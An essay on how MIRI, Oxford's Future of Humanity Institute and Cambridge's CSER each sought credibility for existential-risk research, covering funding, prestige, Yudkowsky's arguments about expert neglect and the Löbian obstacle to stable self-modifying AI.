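# How MIRI, FHI and CSER sought credibility for existential-risk research, and what each route cost

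## Three institutes and a subject without academic standing

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Familiar examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts. Another is artificial intelligence (AI) that becomes far more capable than people and pursues goals that conflict with theirs. Between 2000 and 2012, the founders of three institutes took up these risks: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. The subject had almost no academic standing, and each institute sought credibility for it in a different way. MIRI worked outside universities with money from donors, FHI worked from Oxford's philosophy faculty,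 and CSER started with eminent academics among its founders.

### What the term covers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded FHI, defined the term while at Yale. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are global and terminal. By comparison, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable.

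Neither a world war fought with conventional weapons nor a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan meets this standard, because humanity could recover from either. A catastrophe can, however, meet it without killing anyone. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) includes the case of a stable world regime that permanently blocks technological progress.

"Risk" also has a particular sense here. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not be sure. This is a reasonable way to think about decisions, but it makes claims of existential risk harder to test, since a claim can have been right when it was made even if the feared event turns out to be physically impossible.

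### Why scholars left it alone

Bostrom complained in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. He repeated the complaint in a 2013 paper, with a chart of papers in Scopus, a database of academic literature. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the book *Calamity Theory*, gives the numbers as 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 under "human extinction". The comparison is limited evidence, because a search for that phrase misses most of what physicists, epidemiologists and arms-control specialists had written about particular dangers. But it suggests that few scholars treated those dangers as one subject.

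Bostrom listed several good reasons for this. The worst risks came from technologies that did not yet exist. The work cut across disciplines, so no department was responsible for it, and the biggest risks did not suit any ready-made research method. Data were scarce because *Existential Risks* concerns disasters that would leave nobody to learn from them, and Bostrom points out there that trial and error is useless against such disasters. Researchers had opinion instead. Bostrom cites an informal poll of mainly academic experts that gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100, but he concedes that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgment.

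Existential risk was also associated with speculative scenarios and with venues outside the academic mainstream. The 2002 paper ranks possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanomachines comes first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, ahead of engineered disease. Bostrom acknowledged that the simulation entry might strike some readers as frivolous, but replied that leaving it out would be intellectually dishonest while the argument for it stood unrefuted. That is a respectable answer, but the entry still gave sceptical readers an excuse to stop reading. Bostrom had presented an earlier version at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation in Palo Alto, and published the paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.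 Bostrom's entry in Oxford's research archive marks the paper as peer-reviewed, but the journal was not among the leading ones in philosophy or risk analysis.

Existential-risk research still met ridicule at Oxford. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* treated FHI's concerns with some amusement and called the dung beetle complaint "amusingly wrong-headed". Academics who worked on AI were even less receptive. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI safety work as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Saphra says the field is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

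Money was the remaining obstacle. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI for many years, recalls in his closing history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom worried that any money that did arrive might go to minor risks that an established discipline could study with familiar methods, rather than to machine superintelligence and the other speculative dangers he thought far more important. The subject could then gain academic standing while neglecting the risks its founders cared about most.

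### The three institutes

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is why older texts say "SIAI" or "SI"; it took its present name in 2013. It is an American nonprofit that employs its own staff, and it relied on private donations, with the investor Peter Thiel as a key early donor. Its official purpose at the start was to build a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was MIRI's early name for AI that is far more capable than people and has goals compatible with human interests.

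Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, and it lasted until 2024. FHI had no legal existence apart from the university, which employed its researchers and administered its money. For years it shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, whose subject was more conventional. The first funds came from James Martin, a writer on technology, through the Oxford school then named after him. Private philanthropists later supplied a large share of the budget.

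CSER came last. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn announced it in 2012 as a research centre of the University of Cambridge, which employed its staff. Price held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair. Rees was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the centre seed money, and research grants followed.

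### Credible to whom, and why

The credibility that matters for these institutes is an audience's readiness to take a claim seriously before checking it. It depends on the audience, so a philosopher on an appointment panel, a foundation officer, a civil servant and a gifted mathematics student may give the same argument about AI very different amounts of their time.

A claim does not become credible just by being true. In *Cordelia's Love*, the historian of science Steven Shapin (1995) draws this point from *King Lear*, in which Cordelia tells her father the plain truth about her love for him, but he believes her sisters, who flatter him. A review in The New York Review of Books summarizes Shapin's point as "validity does not equal credibility". Listeners also weigh what kind of person is speaking, and in what language.

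In a 2011 interview, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned MIRI's staff about whether donors should support the institute. He already accepted many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk (Karnofsky 2011). He still declined to endorse MIRI, for two kinds of reason.

Karnofsky knew too little about AI research to trust his own intuition, so he looked at how better-placed people treated MIRI. The famous ones mostly ignored its arguments. Impressive people spoke at its conferences, but few explicitly endorsed its mission. In response, MIRI's staff pointed to Thiel and Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to MIRI's ideas and had found none. This had some effect on Karnofsky, who said that a conversation with Tallinn might be enough to change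 his opinion of the organisation.

The other concerned results. Karnofsky saw little that MIRI had achieved of the sort that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions. The mission did not strictly require any of these, but Karnofsky reasoned that a team with rare ability ought to be able to show it in a way outsiders could see.

The same is true outside AI. The blog post *Intellectual Status Isn't That Different* lists ties to high-status people and institutions, and involvement in difficult achievements, among the ordinary markers by which people rank intellectuals. Association adds credibility at once to whatever the speaker claims, good or bad, while results take years and add credibility only to claims the audience thinks are related. Karnofsky discounted MIRI's publications because they were in philosophy, which seemed of doubtful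 relevance to building safe AI. A journal article can provide both kinds of credibility, since an editor and referees have approved it and readers can check its contents. MIRI's staff said openly that they published partly for prestige.

Existential-risk institutes find it unusually hard to earn credibility through results. They cannot point to an extinction that their research prevented, so any checkable success must come from neighbouring work, which has drawbacks of its own. MIRI's staff had doubts about patents and commercial products, because generally useful knowledge about building AI could help somebody else build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky was understandably sceptical, since outsiders cannot easily tell a group that keeps its best work private for safety from a group with no such work. He thought a team with unique insights ought to be able to publish or sell something in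 a harmless area, such as speech recognition or translation. The staff disagreed, and may have been right, but they said they were still discussing the question and could change their minds.

### Why high-status backers might matter

Sociologists have studied how unpopular ideas gain a place in universities. Frickel and Gross's "A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements" (*American Sociological Review*, 2005) treats new schools of thought much as other sociologists treat protest movements. It defines a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Such a movement may try to change theories or methods, or simply to draw attention to a neglected topic. Existential-risk research fits the last description well, although much of the resistance it met was indifference.

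Their theory has four propositions. A movement is "more likely to emerge when high-status intellectual actors harbor complaints" about the main tendencies of their day. It is more likely to succeed with access to key resources, such as jobs, funding and prestige. It also does better with access to places where members can meet potential recruits, such as departments, laboratories and conferences. Its success depends on members framing their ideas in ways that relate to the field's existing concerns.

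According to a reader's notes on the article, *R5* (2023), the first proposition rests on the idea that a public break with the mainstream endangers a scholar's career, and that older scholars of high standing have the freedom and resources to take the risk. A famous professor therefore risks less by going first than a doctoral student does.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, interviewed Scott Frickel about this theory for MIRI's website. In the interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel calls it a "largely mistaken belief" that the best new ideas drive science. He thinks good ideas are necessary but not enough, and that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances behind them.

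The theory is less general than its title suggests. Its propositions generalise from a set of case studies, and Frickel tells Muehlhauser that case studies by themselves do not yield general knowledge. A post on the blog Understanding Society, *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), argues that "general theory" is too grand a name for some generalisations about what helps or hinders a movement. The proposition about high-status actors concerns only how likely a movement is to emerge. MIRI fits that proposition poorly, since its founders were not established scholars and it opened five years before FHI. One could reply that MIRI in 2000 was trying to build a machine and had not yet joined any movement to change what universities study. The theory does give a reason to expect that CSER, with Rees and Price among its founders, would have an easier time than MIRI had.

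### The hypothesis of 2011

The case for MIRI staying outside a university depends on prestige having drawbacks, an idea someone stated in an online discussion before CSER existed. If prestige only helped, MIRI should have joined a university as soon as it could.

Sotala (2011) compared the output of MIRI and FHI to decide which deserved a donation. The post, *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. One commenter suggested that the two institutes might complement each other. FHI could draw on "establishment" resources such as its university affiliation, but was "forced to follow a more conservative path". MIRI had less money and lacked the prestige, but was "permitted to take radical new directions". The commenter was "not quite sure of this". A MIRI employee in the same discussion took a similar view, crediting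 FHI with peer-reviewed papers and MIRI with "the ability to do weird things".

Sotala's own figures give the idea some support. The 22 journal articles that FHI chose to highlight had 59 citations between them, and 39 of those were to a single article on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs and other means to improve thinking. FHI's greatest success with academic readers in those years was therefore on a topic fairly distant from human extinction. MIRI's 15 papers from the same period had one citation between them. MIRI also had about a million words of Yudkowsky's essays and a forum with over a million visitors, but a university department would not have known how to assess either. The claim about money looks weaker. Estimates in the discussion put FHI's funding for 2008–09 at around $711,000, compared with revenue of $628,000 for MIRI in 2009.

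There is also a serious reason to expect the opposite. If high standing protects people who take risks, as Frickel and Gross suppose, then prestigious scholars should take more of them. Koppman and Leahey (2019), in *Who moves to the methodological edge*, apply this reasoning to research methods and expect scholars at high-status institutions to be more likely to use unconventional ones. An unconventional method is a smaller risk than a disreputable subject, but the disagreement may also depend on whether the prestige belongs to the scholar or to the institution. A former president of the Royal Society has little left to fear from referees and appointment panels, while a young researcher on a fixed-term contract at a prestigious university still has a career to make and may well have to be careful. If so, FHI, whose early standing came largely from Oxford, should have felt more pressure to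 be cautious than CSER's founders did.

The other half of the hypothesis, that outsiders are free, also needs testing, because an institute without prestige still needs funders and may want prestige badly enough to change its work. By the time of the LessWrong discussion, MIRI's staff had told Karnofsky that they were pushing to publish in traditional academic journals and looking for more prestigious affiliations. Another commenter thought that FHI had begun with academic respect and moved towards existential risk, while MIRI was now moving in the opposite direction.

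## The case for working outside universities: MIRI

Luke Muehlhauser, the employee who credited MIRI with "the ability to do weird things", became its executive director later in 2011. He was impressed by FHI's output and thought its place in Oxford brought the subject credibility and funding. But MIRI was independent and, in his words, "less constrained by conservatism or the university system". He was glad to work for the more flexible of the two, and he listed what he thought that flexibility had produced.

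### What MIRI did with its freedom

The first item on the list is the early theory of Friendly AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, which analyzed how to design a machine that stays Friendly while it makes itself more intelligent. Muehlhauser considered it far ahead of anything else then available in machine ethics, the academic study of how machines should behave.

Everything else on the list is a way of reaching people. It includes LessWrong; the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning; *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published free online in which Harry tries to reason like a scientist; and the Singularity Summits, public conferences on the future of technology that MIRI ran every year from 2006 to 2012. Muehlhauser later added MIRI's behind-the-scenes work with Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, two organisations that advise people on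 giving and careers. He thought this work had led their supporters to take existential risk seriously.

In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) reports that by the start of 2014 the unfinished novel had about half a million words and at least 15 million page views. It also had more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on a site with over 500,000 of them. At least one gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad came to MIRI's workshops because of the novel.

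MIRI wanted to attract recruits like that. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about the risk. Until very recently, he said, MIRI had lacked both, so it had mostly built up a following. The Summits also brought in academics such as the philosopher David Chalmers, who went on to write about superintelligence.

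Not all of this required independence. A university could have hosted the Summits. FHI claimed part of the credit for LessWrong, which began as a joint project, and Yudkowsky wrote the novel in his off hours, as a lecturer might have done. The Sequences are a better example of work that needed independence. MIRI paid salaries to only three people in both 2008 and 2009, yet it let its leading researcher put much of his effort into essays that were not peer-reviewed. Few heads of department could have agreed to that, because they would have had little to show when the university asked for publications.

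### Yudkowsky on experts and incentives

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) later presented a general theory of when an outsider can do better than qualified people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called its insights into how bureaucracies fail "gold" in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, though he noted that he and Yudkowsky had not always agreed.

The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), includes a case where amateurs should defer. Thousands of well-paid specialists compete to price the shares of large companies. Anyone who finds a mistake can profit by trading on it, which helps correct the price. An amateur who thinks he has spotted an obvious mispricing is therefore almost certainly wrong.

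Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. A single committee set the policy, and its members earned no bonus when the economy grew. An outsider who knew better could not overrule them, and he could not profit from his knowledge because share prices already reflected the bad policy. An error could therefore last for years even with able people on the committee. Yudkowsky concludes that a prestigious position is weak evidence of good judgment in a field that works like this.

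Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to universities. Before 2015, he writes, plenty of people worked on making AI more capable and almost nobody worked on giving it safe goals. He argues that academics' neglect of safety was not good evidence that there was no useful work to do, because they and their funders had little to lose by neglecting it. A grant-maker's pay, for example, does not fall when an important problem goes unfunded.

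*Hero Licensing*, a supplement to the book, is an imaginary conversation set in 2010. Yudkowsky uses "hero license" to mean the standing that people expect someone to have before he attempts anything important. Maude, a character in the conversation, thinks he lacks it. She first suggests that people who study drone warfare, unemployment and machine ethics have the problem covered. She then supposes that grant-makers have looked into it and found it unimportant, and later that they have sensibly decided to wait until AI is more advanced. Yudkowsky asks where the papers are that reach these conclusions. He suspects that Maude is reasoning backwards from a feeling that someone of his rank could not have noticed what professors had missed.

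People in Europe's existential-risk community once asked Yudkowsky why MIRI thought it could do better than academia. He answered that individual donors funded MIRI, so its researchers did not have to publish constantly or compete for space in the best journals, and they could take on long projects that might fail. He accepted that they would fall behind academics in journal publications as a result. He recalls that his listeners thought he was ranking MIRI above universities, when he meant that its incentives suited one particular kind of problem.

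That claim is fairly modest and plausible. But one critic objected that grant reviewers know roughly as much as the applicant, whereas an independent institute's donors usually judge its work in less depth. MIRI may therefore have avoided bad incentives but accepted weaker scrutiny.

### Telling a correct outsider from a crank

Yudkowsky calls the opposing view "modesty". Its defenders point out that most people who think they know better than the experts are wrong, yet feel just as sure as the few who are right. *Inadequacy and Modesty* quotes the software developer Hal Finney, who followed majority opinion on most questions unless he had very good reasons to depart from it.

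Widespread deference has a drawback, however, as *In defence of epistemic modesty* acknowledges while arguing for it. Suppose Adam gives some claim a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice gives it 0.4. Beatrice moves halfway towards Adam's view, to 0.6. Charlie, who also started at 0.4, averages his own view with the two he hears and gets 0.6. This is higher than the average of the three original estimates, about 0.53, because Adam has influenced Charlie twice, once directly and once through Beatrice. If everyone in a field behaves like this, a few early opinions can look like a consensus, so it helps to have some people who make up their own minds first.

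If nobody gains by studying a problem, a lack of papers on it is weak evidence that the problem isn't real. A reasoned rejection deserves much more weight, because experts' bad incentives don't refute their arguments. In 2010 MIRI mostly faced a lack of papers. Yudkowsky notes that AI researchers at all levels of seniority were happy to discuss self-improving machines in person, and that the most commonly used undergraduate textbook covered the subject. He knew of no analysis that had concluded it was not worth studying. I think MIRI was therefore right not to infer much from academic neglect.

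Showing that experts have ignored a problem does not show that the outsider has understood it. A crank can describe a field's bad incentives accurately and still hold a false theory. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He thinks picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution. He expects a person to improve substantially on civilisation's knowledge perhaps twice in a lifetime, after years of effort, and regards anyone who claims more than ten such successes as a crackpot. MIRI's work belongs in this hardest category, because in 2001 there were no rival schools of Friendly AI theorists for Yudkowsky to choose between.

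His main example does not reach that standard, since prominent economists had already criticised the Bank of Japan. It may not even show that he chose the right side. Yudkowsky wrote that the bank changed course in 2013 and that real growth immediately reached 2.3%, after a period of falling output. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession, and found no clear change in the trend afterwards. Barnett does not say that the new policy was wrong, and a defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the bank never went far enough. But then nobody has tried the policy he wanted, so the episode cannot show that he knew better than the bank.

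A record of predictions is more useful than a theory of incentives. Yudkowsky recommends betting real money, and he is open about his mistakes. He bet $25 against the discovery of the Higgs boson, endorsed a theory of obesity that he now considers badly wrong, and lost money to a friend who expected faster progress in AI on certain measures. This candour counts in his favour, but bets only settle questions that will be answered soon, so they cannot settle whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

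*Hero Licensing* also presents Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel as a successful prediction. In the dialogue, the Yudkowsky of 2010 gives the novel a 10% chance of doing as well as it did, while a sceptic called Pat gives it 0.1%. Yudkowsky invented Pat and wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew the result. When Pat asks for his reasons, the 2010 Yudkowsky says he cannot put the important ones into words. Pat replies that inventors of bad physics theories say the same thing, and the dialogue never fully answers this objection.

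It is much easier to justify letting someone try an idea than to justify believing it. When small lightboxes failed to relieve his wife's severe winter depression, Yudkowsky hung 130 bright bulbs in their home for about $600. He found no study of the idea, but he did not need one because the test was cheap and the result would be plain. She improved a good deal. Letting MIRI work on a neglected problem similarly cost a few salaries, which willing donors paid. That is a good argument for having an institute outside the universities, though it does not oblige anyone to accept the institute's conclusions.

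### A problem without a department

Yudkowsky says nobody else was working on problems such as how to design AI systems that are "stable under self-modification". Suppose a program can rewrite its own code, and each new version is better at rewriting than the last. Its makers want the thousandth version to have the same goal they gave the first, although by then no person will be able to follow the code.

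The program has a reason to help, since a successor with a different goal would be bad for the present one. But checking the successor is difficult because the first version cannot work out everything it will do. Similarly, nobody can predict each move of a much better chess player, because anyone who could would play equally well. The first version therefore has to approve its successor on general grounds.

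Mathematical logic seems to offer a way. Let the first version act only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action serves the goal, and let the second version follow the same rule. The first version then reasons as follows:

1. The second version will take an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action that the second version takes will serve the goal.

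Step 2 conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any ordinary system T strong enough for arithmetic, if T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", then T proves P. To approve its successor, the first version needs T to prove □P → P for every statement P that the successor might rely on. But then T would prove all those statements too, including false ones such as "this disastrous action serves the goal". A consistent system therefore cannot establish its own reliability in the way step 2 requires.

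The first version could still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, one that T can prove sound. The same limit would apply to that successor, so a program meant to grow more capable would have to reason in a weaker system with every generation. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle.

The goal might also drift. A program defines its goal in terms of its model of the world, and a more intelligent version may replace that model. If the old goal refers to "people" and the new model contains only particles, there must be some way to determine which particles count as people. Muehlhauser raised this worry in 2012. He added that the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but that nothing had yet proved that a machine could reliably pursue a fixed set of preferences.

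No department took on this problem, which fit poorly with how universities judge and fund research. A logician would have recognised Löb's theorem but might have seen little new mathematics in applying it to a machine that nobody could build. A computer scientist would probably have wanted a working program. Academic funders prefer problems with a clear target and a track record, and this one had neither. Tenure committees judge young researchers after a few years, and a researcher could easily spend those years discovering that the obvious solutions fail. Even Robin Hanson, an economist with a university post and a long record of writing about the future, had received no research funding for that work before 2016.

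A panel might also have had a good reason to refuse. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. They do not choose their actions by proving theorems, so Löb's theorem does not apply to them directly. MIRI's staff replied to similar criticism that they had never expected advanced AI to look like their formal models. They wanted to clear up basic confusions about reasoning before anyone built a powerful system. This aim is reasonable, but success is hard to recognise, and a panel with many applicants could fairly have preferred another project.

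### Changes of course

MIRI began as an attempt to build superhuman AI, which it now wants governments to prohibit. Yudkowsky's early writings were plans and designs for such an AI, and in July 2001 MIRI started work on Flare, a programming language to help create it. MIRI cancelled Flare in 2003. By then, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky had realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. MIRI nevertheless kept its original official purpose until 2006.

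After years of recruitment, MIRI sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in 2012, cut back its public outreach and concentrated on mathematical research. One employee thinks an ambitious project in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, but was still the right bet.

In 2023 MIRI changed direction again. MIRI (2024) wrote that it now thought alignment research, which tries to give advanced AI the goals its makers intend, was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had also made the public and policymakers readier to discuss that danger, so governments might be willing to act. MIRI's three objectives were now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, communication with a broad audience, and continued research. In its newsletter, MIRI called communication and policy its "new top priority". Duleba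 (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide.

By the end of 2025 MIRI had two main teams. About seven people worked on communications, including Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who had published a book together on the danger that year. The other team worked on technical governance, including how countries could check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden system. It had drafted an international agreement and taken part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. For 2026 MIRI planned to hire, turn its proposals into detailed legislative options and help others who were raising the alarm. It still supported a small amount of alignment research.

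A university centre could hardly have made this switch so freely, because it would have needed the consent of its university and probably of funders who had paid for mathematics. MIRI needed the support of only its own leaders and enough donors. However, American law limits how much lobbying charities like MIRI can do, and a member of its communications team told Roko, a forum user, that its charitable status restricted its work in Washington.

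MIRI has changed its activities more readily than its central argument. Clara Collier, who reviewed the 2025 book in *Asterisk Magazine*, complained that Yudkowsky had once expected a different kind of AI, yet had reached the same conclusions about neural networks. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how the AI was built, because any sufficiently powerful system would be hard to make safe. If that is right, MIRI had no need to change its mind. But then the rise of neural networks, one of the largest surprises in the history of AI, could not count against the argument, so outsiders have reason to want other tests of it.

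The latest change also gave MIRI a new audience in politics. Freedom from journals and tenure committees helps mathematicians work on unfashionable problems, but it does little to persuade politicians. Some readers of the 2024 announcement doubted that an institute that had recruited for technical research could become effective in politics. One predicted that it would gain little influence and discourage others from doing technical work.

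MIRI still defends its independence much as Muehlhauser did. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraising, an employee said MIRI wanted to be able to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without exhaustively justifying every one. The employee accepted that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

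## The case for a base in Oxford philosophy: FHI

Nick Bostrom shared many of MIRI's concerns but already held a university post. From 2003 to 2005 he was a British Academy postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Such a fellowship pays one person for a fixed term, so he needed a patron before he could hire anyone else.

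### A gift to Oxford

The patron was James Martin, who had succeeded in the information-technology business, written more than 100 books and settled on a private island in Bermuda. According to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom learned through Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office.

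FHI's staff tell a more dramatic story, in which the university seated Bostrom beside Martin at a donor dinner and Bostrom won him over by talking about existential risk. The story may be true, but Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, could find only second-hand versions. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which and says there was no single turning point.

In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift up to then. The university used it to set up the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, which housed several interdisciplinary institutes. A small part of the gift paid for FHI, enough to fund a few people for three years. Martin believed that this century would make or break humanity, and Sandberg recalls him arguing for FHI on his visits to Oxford. Within the school, FHI's job was to look out for long-term,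 overarching issues while the other institutes worked on more specific ones.

FHI therefore owed its start to a rich sympathiser, much as MIRI did. Nobody had to persuade an ordinary grant panel that research on human extinction deserved money more than an established subject. But Martin gave his money to a university, so FHI's researchers had an Oxford affiliation before they had published anything as a group.

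### Why a philosophy faculty could house it

Bostrom needed colleagues who would take seriously an argument about something nobody has observed. Philosophers do this routinely, and by 2003 two of their journals had published such arguments of his. One, in *Philosophical Quarterly*, concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate their ancestors, almost none of the survivors choose to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The other, "Astronomical Waste" in *Utilitas*, argues that the future could hold so much happiness that any delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. A referee can check, without running an experiment, whether these conclusions follow from their premises. That makes philosophy a good base for such work, but it also means that a paper can pass review when nobody knows whether its premises are true.

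In 2005, Bostrom and the cosmologist Max Tegmark published an early FHI paper in *Nature* that went further, giving a figure for how often natural processes destroy whole planets. The Earth's survival for about 4.5 billion years is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before such an event had reached their part of space. Because the Earth formed fairly late compared with similar planets, they inferred that such events strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. The argument uses data about planets but none about the catastrophe itself, and it covers causes that nobody has yet thought of. It does not cover dangers that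 people create, which worried Bostrom most.

Practical ethics was the other reason philosophy suited FHI. The Uehiro Centre, which shared offices with FHI, had existed since 2003, and its staff already worked on the ethics of new technology. Sandberg writes that practical ethics can extend beyond bedside medicine to global policy and future generations. FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, was work of this kind. The European Union funded it from 2006 to 2008, and the Oxford team studied cognitive enhancement. FHI's researchers delivered the promised work while trying to keep some time for the questions they cared about more.

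### The greenhouse

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its staff would notice a topic that other academics had overlooked, work on it under shelter, and show that progress was possible. They would then attract good researchers to it and, once it could survive elsewhere, move on to something new. In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom called the research agenda "opportunistic". He meant that FHI chose questions that were open to analysis and where a new insight would most help humanity navigate its future.

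FHI sheltered its researchers partly by not requiring them to teach and by holding few planning meetings. Bostrom told Ough that he thought of them as jewels and wanted to build a setting that would let them shine with as few distractions as possible.

*PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009), a job advertisement reprinted on a machine ethics blog, offered a two-year fellowship at £28,839 to £38,757 a year. Applicants could come from any discipline, and the fellow would run an independent research programme. The fellow would also assist Bostrom and take on examining and administrative duties for the philosophy faculty "as required", so the post did not fully protect research time.

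FHI used short contracts deliberately. Sandberg says it was practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so FHI could take a chance on unusual people only if their jobs ended automatically. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. This was a sensible way to run an experimental institute, but it weakened the protection that FHI promised, because a researcher who would probably be looking for work in two years had good reason to write papers that another department would recognise.

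FHI wound down most of its work on human enhancement from about 2010 because AI and global catastrophes now looked more important. Other academics and the public were still very interested in enhancement, and the work had produced FHI's most cited article of the period. An institute that keeps changing topics gives up the standing it has earned in each field. The Oxford name helped make up for that loss, since it stayed the same whatever the topic.

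### From a neglected subject to a published field

FHI's work on global catastrophic risk, which began to take shape in 2007 and 2008, best illustrates the method. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave the term a fairly low threshold. According to Seth Baum's (2009) review in *Risk Analysis*, they counted any event that causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 1918 influenza pandemic easily qualifies, though it came nowhere near ending humanity. By using the wider term, FHI could invite people who had spent their careers on asteroids, epidemics or nuclear weapons and had never needed to think about extinction.

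The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) organised a conference in Oxford for 17 to 20 July 2008, saying it hoped to "increase academic interest in this neglected area". Its provisional programme listed an opening lecture by the former diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell and later talks on comets, the 1918 pandemic, biological weapons and nuclear terrorism.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was scheduled to speak twice at the conference. On the first full day, his lecture on thinking rationally about the end of the world came between those of Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, and Michelangelo Mangano, a particle physicist. On the last day he spoke about AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, FHI's web page listing the lectures, gives no title for Yudkowsky, who had left high school to teach himself. The other speakers on general themes include professors, doctors and a knight.

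People who had never heard of FHI could see that the conference was Oxford's. Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) reported it under the university's name and identified FHI as part of the philosophy faculty. The university also put the talks on its podcast site.

On the first evening, FHI launched *Global catastrophic risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), which Oxford University Press published with a foreword by Martin Rees. The book had 25 authors by Baum's count, including Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, and Yacov Haimes, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis. Yudkowsky wrote two of the 22 chapters, one on the biases that distort people's judgment of global risks and one on AI.

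Inclusion in the book brought Yudkowsky readers whom MIRI would have struggled to reach. A reviewer in *Disaster Prevention and Management* (*Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2009) singled out the chapter on biases as a clear overview, mentioned Yudkowsky's post at the Singularity Institute, and described the book as "risk assessment meets science fiction". Baum found some chapters clearly more authoritative than others, but was particularly glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which lacked strong institutional support. He thought global catastrophic risk was emerging as a field of its own. Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, called the essays "learned and generally balanced".

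The established contributors did not necessarily agree with Yudkowsky, or even with the editors. One of them wrote on Econlib (2008) that the book had "ultimately failed to scare me". Of all its threats, only nuclear war gave him pause. He still thought the subject worth studying. He reasoned that if each of seven billion people faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying from some danger, the expected toll is 7,000 deaths, or $70 billion at $10 million a life. A chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that danger is then worth $70,000.

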